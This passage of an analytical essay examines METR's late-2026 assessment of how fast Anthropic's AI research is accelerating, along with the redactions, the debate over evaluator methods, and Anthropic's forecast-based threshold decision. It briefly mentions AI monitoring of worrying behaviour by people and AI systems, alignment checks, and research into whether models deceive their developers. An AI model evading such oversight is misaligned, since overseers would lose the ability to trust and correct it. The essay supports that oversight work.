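On the same day, METR published a second, larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its OpenAI review, METR had relied partly on the company's written answers to a checklist, but at Anthropic its staff could examine internal data directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

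The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes many benchmark scores in one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Under a strict cutoff of 2.0, an estimate of 1.9 would count as Anthropic not having doubled its pace. But if the interval reflects ordinary statistical error, the true figure has a roughly 40% chance of being above 2, and the choice of analysis adds more uncertainty.

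When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

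Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone fit a pattern in which progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Data on unreleased internal models don't fit that pattern, so outsiders working carefully from public data could have reached the wrong answer.

METR's team combined the index, the interviews and the other data by judgment, without a formula. Most of those who had worked on the study concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but thought that other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth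 in computing power did not explain the change.

This is a much better way to express a judgment than the February survey, because it gives readers a central estimate, a range, the kind of task it applies to and a separate guess about the cause. The word "most" still doesn't show how many of the team disagreed, or in which direction. The summary line of the public report by AP (2026) is also less careful, stating only that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

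The estimate is relevant to the policy's question but doesn't settle it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The policy requires AI to explain a substantial part of the doubling, not all of it. METR's baseline period runs to October 2025, so if AI was already helping noticeably by then, the true pace without AI was slower than the baseline and the factor is higher than 1.9.

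Cotra compared the public report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion is compatible with that of the researchers who leaned toward "not crossed", because they were assessing the situation as of July 15 and she was writing in November.

### What the redactions left out

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the November study, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, since a report on how AI speeds up research could show other developers how to do the same. But the redactions also leave readers to take much of the case on trust. Cotra notes that even the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are missing.

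According to METR's October 14 statement of its approach to risk assessment, METR can disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. The November study also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

The publication terms improved during the year. In the spring Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, although it removed nothing. It kept that right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review that METR staff wrote solely from the company's internal report. A veto could let a company block a review without readers ever knowing about it, but for the two November documents METR describes only a right to redact.

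*An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published on October 15, 2026, explains why the company prefers giving independent evaluators access to its safety information over publishing all of it. Some of that information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators access similar to an employee's and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess.

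Brinsa complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions if the study could not have happened without them, but wants Congress to obtain the full report.

### Checking claims or publishing evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators should spend less effort checking companies' claims and more producing evidence. She wrote this in September, before the METR study appeared. She says the science of losing control of AI is very young, companies' claims about it are too general to verify or disprove cleanly, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. An evaluator who only checks claims will miss whatever the company left out.

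She would have evaluators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, testing them creatively, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their judgment on every hard question. She expects this to help competitors, who learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. It would also let scientists outside the industry take part, who gain less than company employees from faster AI development. And it would expose weak evaluators, because readers who see only a favorable verdict can't easily tell whether the evaluation was thorough.

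Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite design. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, would build assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims, drawing on auditing in other high-stakes industries. With a fixed list of claims, the evaluator knows what to check and the company can't change its argument afterwards.

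Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports both checking specific claims and investigating more openly. METR found the miscounted answer and the factor of 1.97 by checking specific statements, and an open-ended investigation might not have looked at either. But "the risk is very low" was too broad to check this way, so METR had to use its own evidence to judge it. The estimate of 1.9 came from measuring Anthropic's pace directly. Evaluators could do both, as METR did on November 5 when it published a review of the company's claims alongside its own investigation.

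*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to raise alarms. Frequent reports would have helped here, since METR's verdict on the July 15 models appeared 16 weeks later.

Neither design removes the need for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Publishing the evidence would at least let other experts judge it independently, and the extent of their disagreement would show how much a verdict depended on the reviewers rather than the data.

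### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's position changed over successive versions of a filing for investors. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress" rather than the performance of current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

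A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing reflects Anthropic's expectations for its future research.

Anthropic uses a forecast because much of the available evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Benchmarks measure finished models, months after the research behind them was done. If a company needs six months of results to confirm that its pace has doubled, it will by then have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. The policy allows Anthropic to act before it has that confirmation.

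The policy calls for Anthropic to record critical AI development work, which it calls "eyes on everything", and to use AI to look for worrying behavior by people and AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than its public bug-bounty programs do. Stricter measures appear only as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the November 10 filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

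A company that reports crossing its own threshold is easier to believe than one that reports staying under it, because crossing brings extra duties. That argument is weaker in a document for investors, some of whom may welcome news that research is speeding up. Outsiders can't resolve this by examining the evidence, because Anthropic redacted material that, according to METR, included forecasts for future models. The filing also doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. With those details, anyone could later check whether the forecast was right.
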